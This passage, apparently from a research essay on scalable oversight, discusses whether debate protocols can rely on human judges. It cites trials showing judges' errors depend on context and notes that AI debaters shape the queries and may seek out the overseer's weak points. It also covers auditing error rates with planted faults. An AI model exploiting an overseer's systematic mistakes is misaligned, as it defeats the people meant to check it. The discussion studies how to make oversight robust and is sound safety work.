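An oracle's answer depends only on the question, but the trials show that a person's answer also depends on what they have read and already believe. We can keep the model by counting all of this as part of the question, as we did earlier with the time of day. But "clause 40 with the defender's argument" is then a different query from "clause 40", and an error rate measured on one may not apply to the other. The AI systems also write part of every query, so they influence which mistakes the overseer makes. And as Holland and colleagues found, even a correct verdict doesn't limit what else an exchange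 conveys to the overseer.

The trials test something harder than the theoretical protocols require, so their results don't refute the protocols. Judges in the trials read a whole debate and decide a large question, while the protocols narrow the dispute until the overseer judges only a single clause or step. People may make far fewer mistakes on such small questions, but none of these trials measured this. A more informative test of the theory would measure error rates on the final questions of real disputes, where the AI systems have already looked for the overseer's weak points. A protocol for robust computations can tolerate mistakes up to a known fraction, so the error rate would have to stay below that limit under those conditions.

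*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) also places the human answers at the end of a larger line of reasoning, and discusses how to strengthen debate against systematic mistakes. Designers can choose when to consult people, whether to show them counterarguments and how to train them. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could find out what fraction of answers is wrong, since many of the questions that need human judgement have no independent source of truth. An auditor can plant known faults in a contract and count how many the lawyers miss. But the auditor can only plant faults they recognise, so this test won't reveal a misconception that the auditor and the lawyers share.
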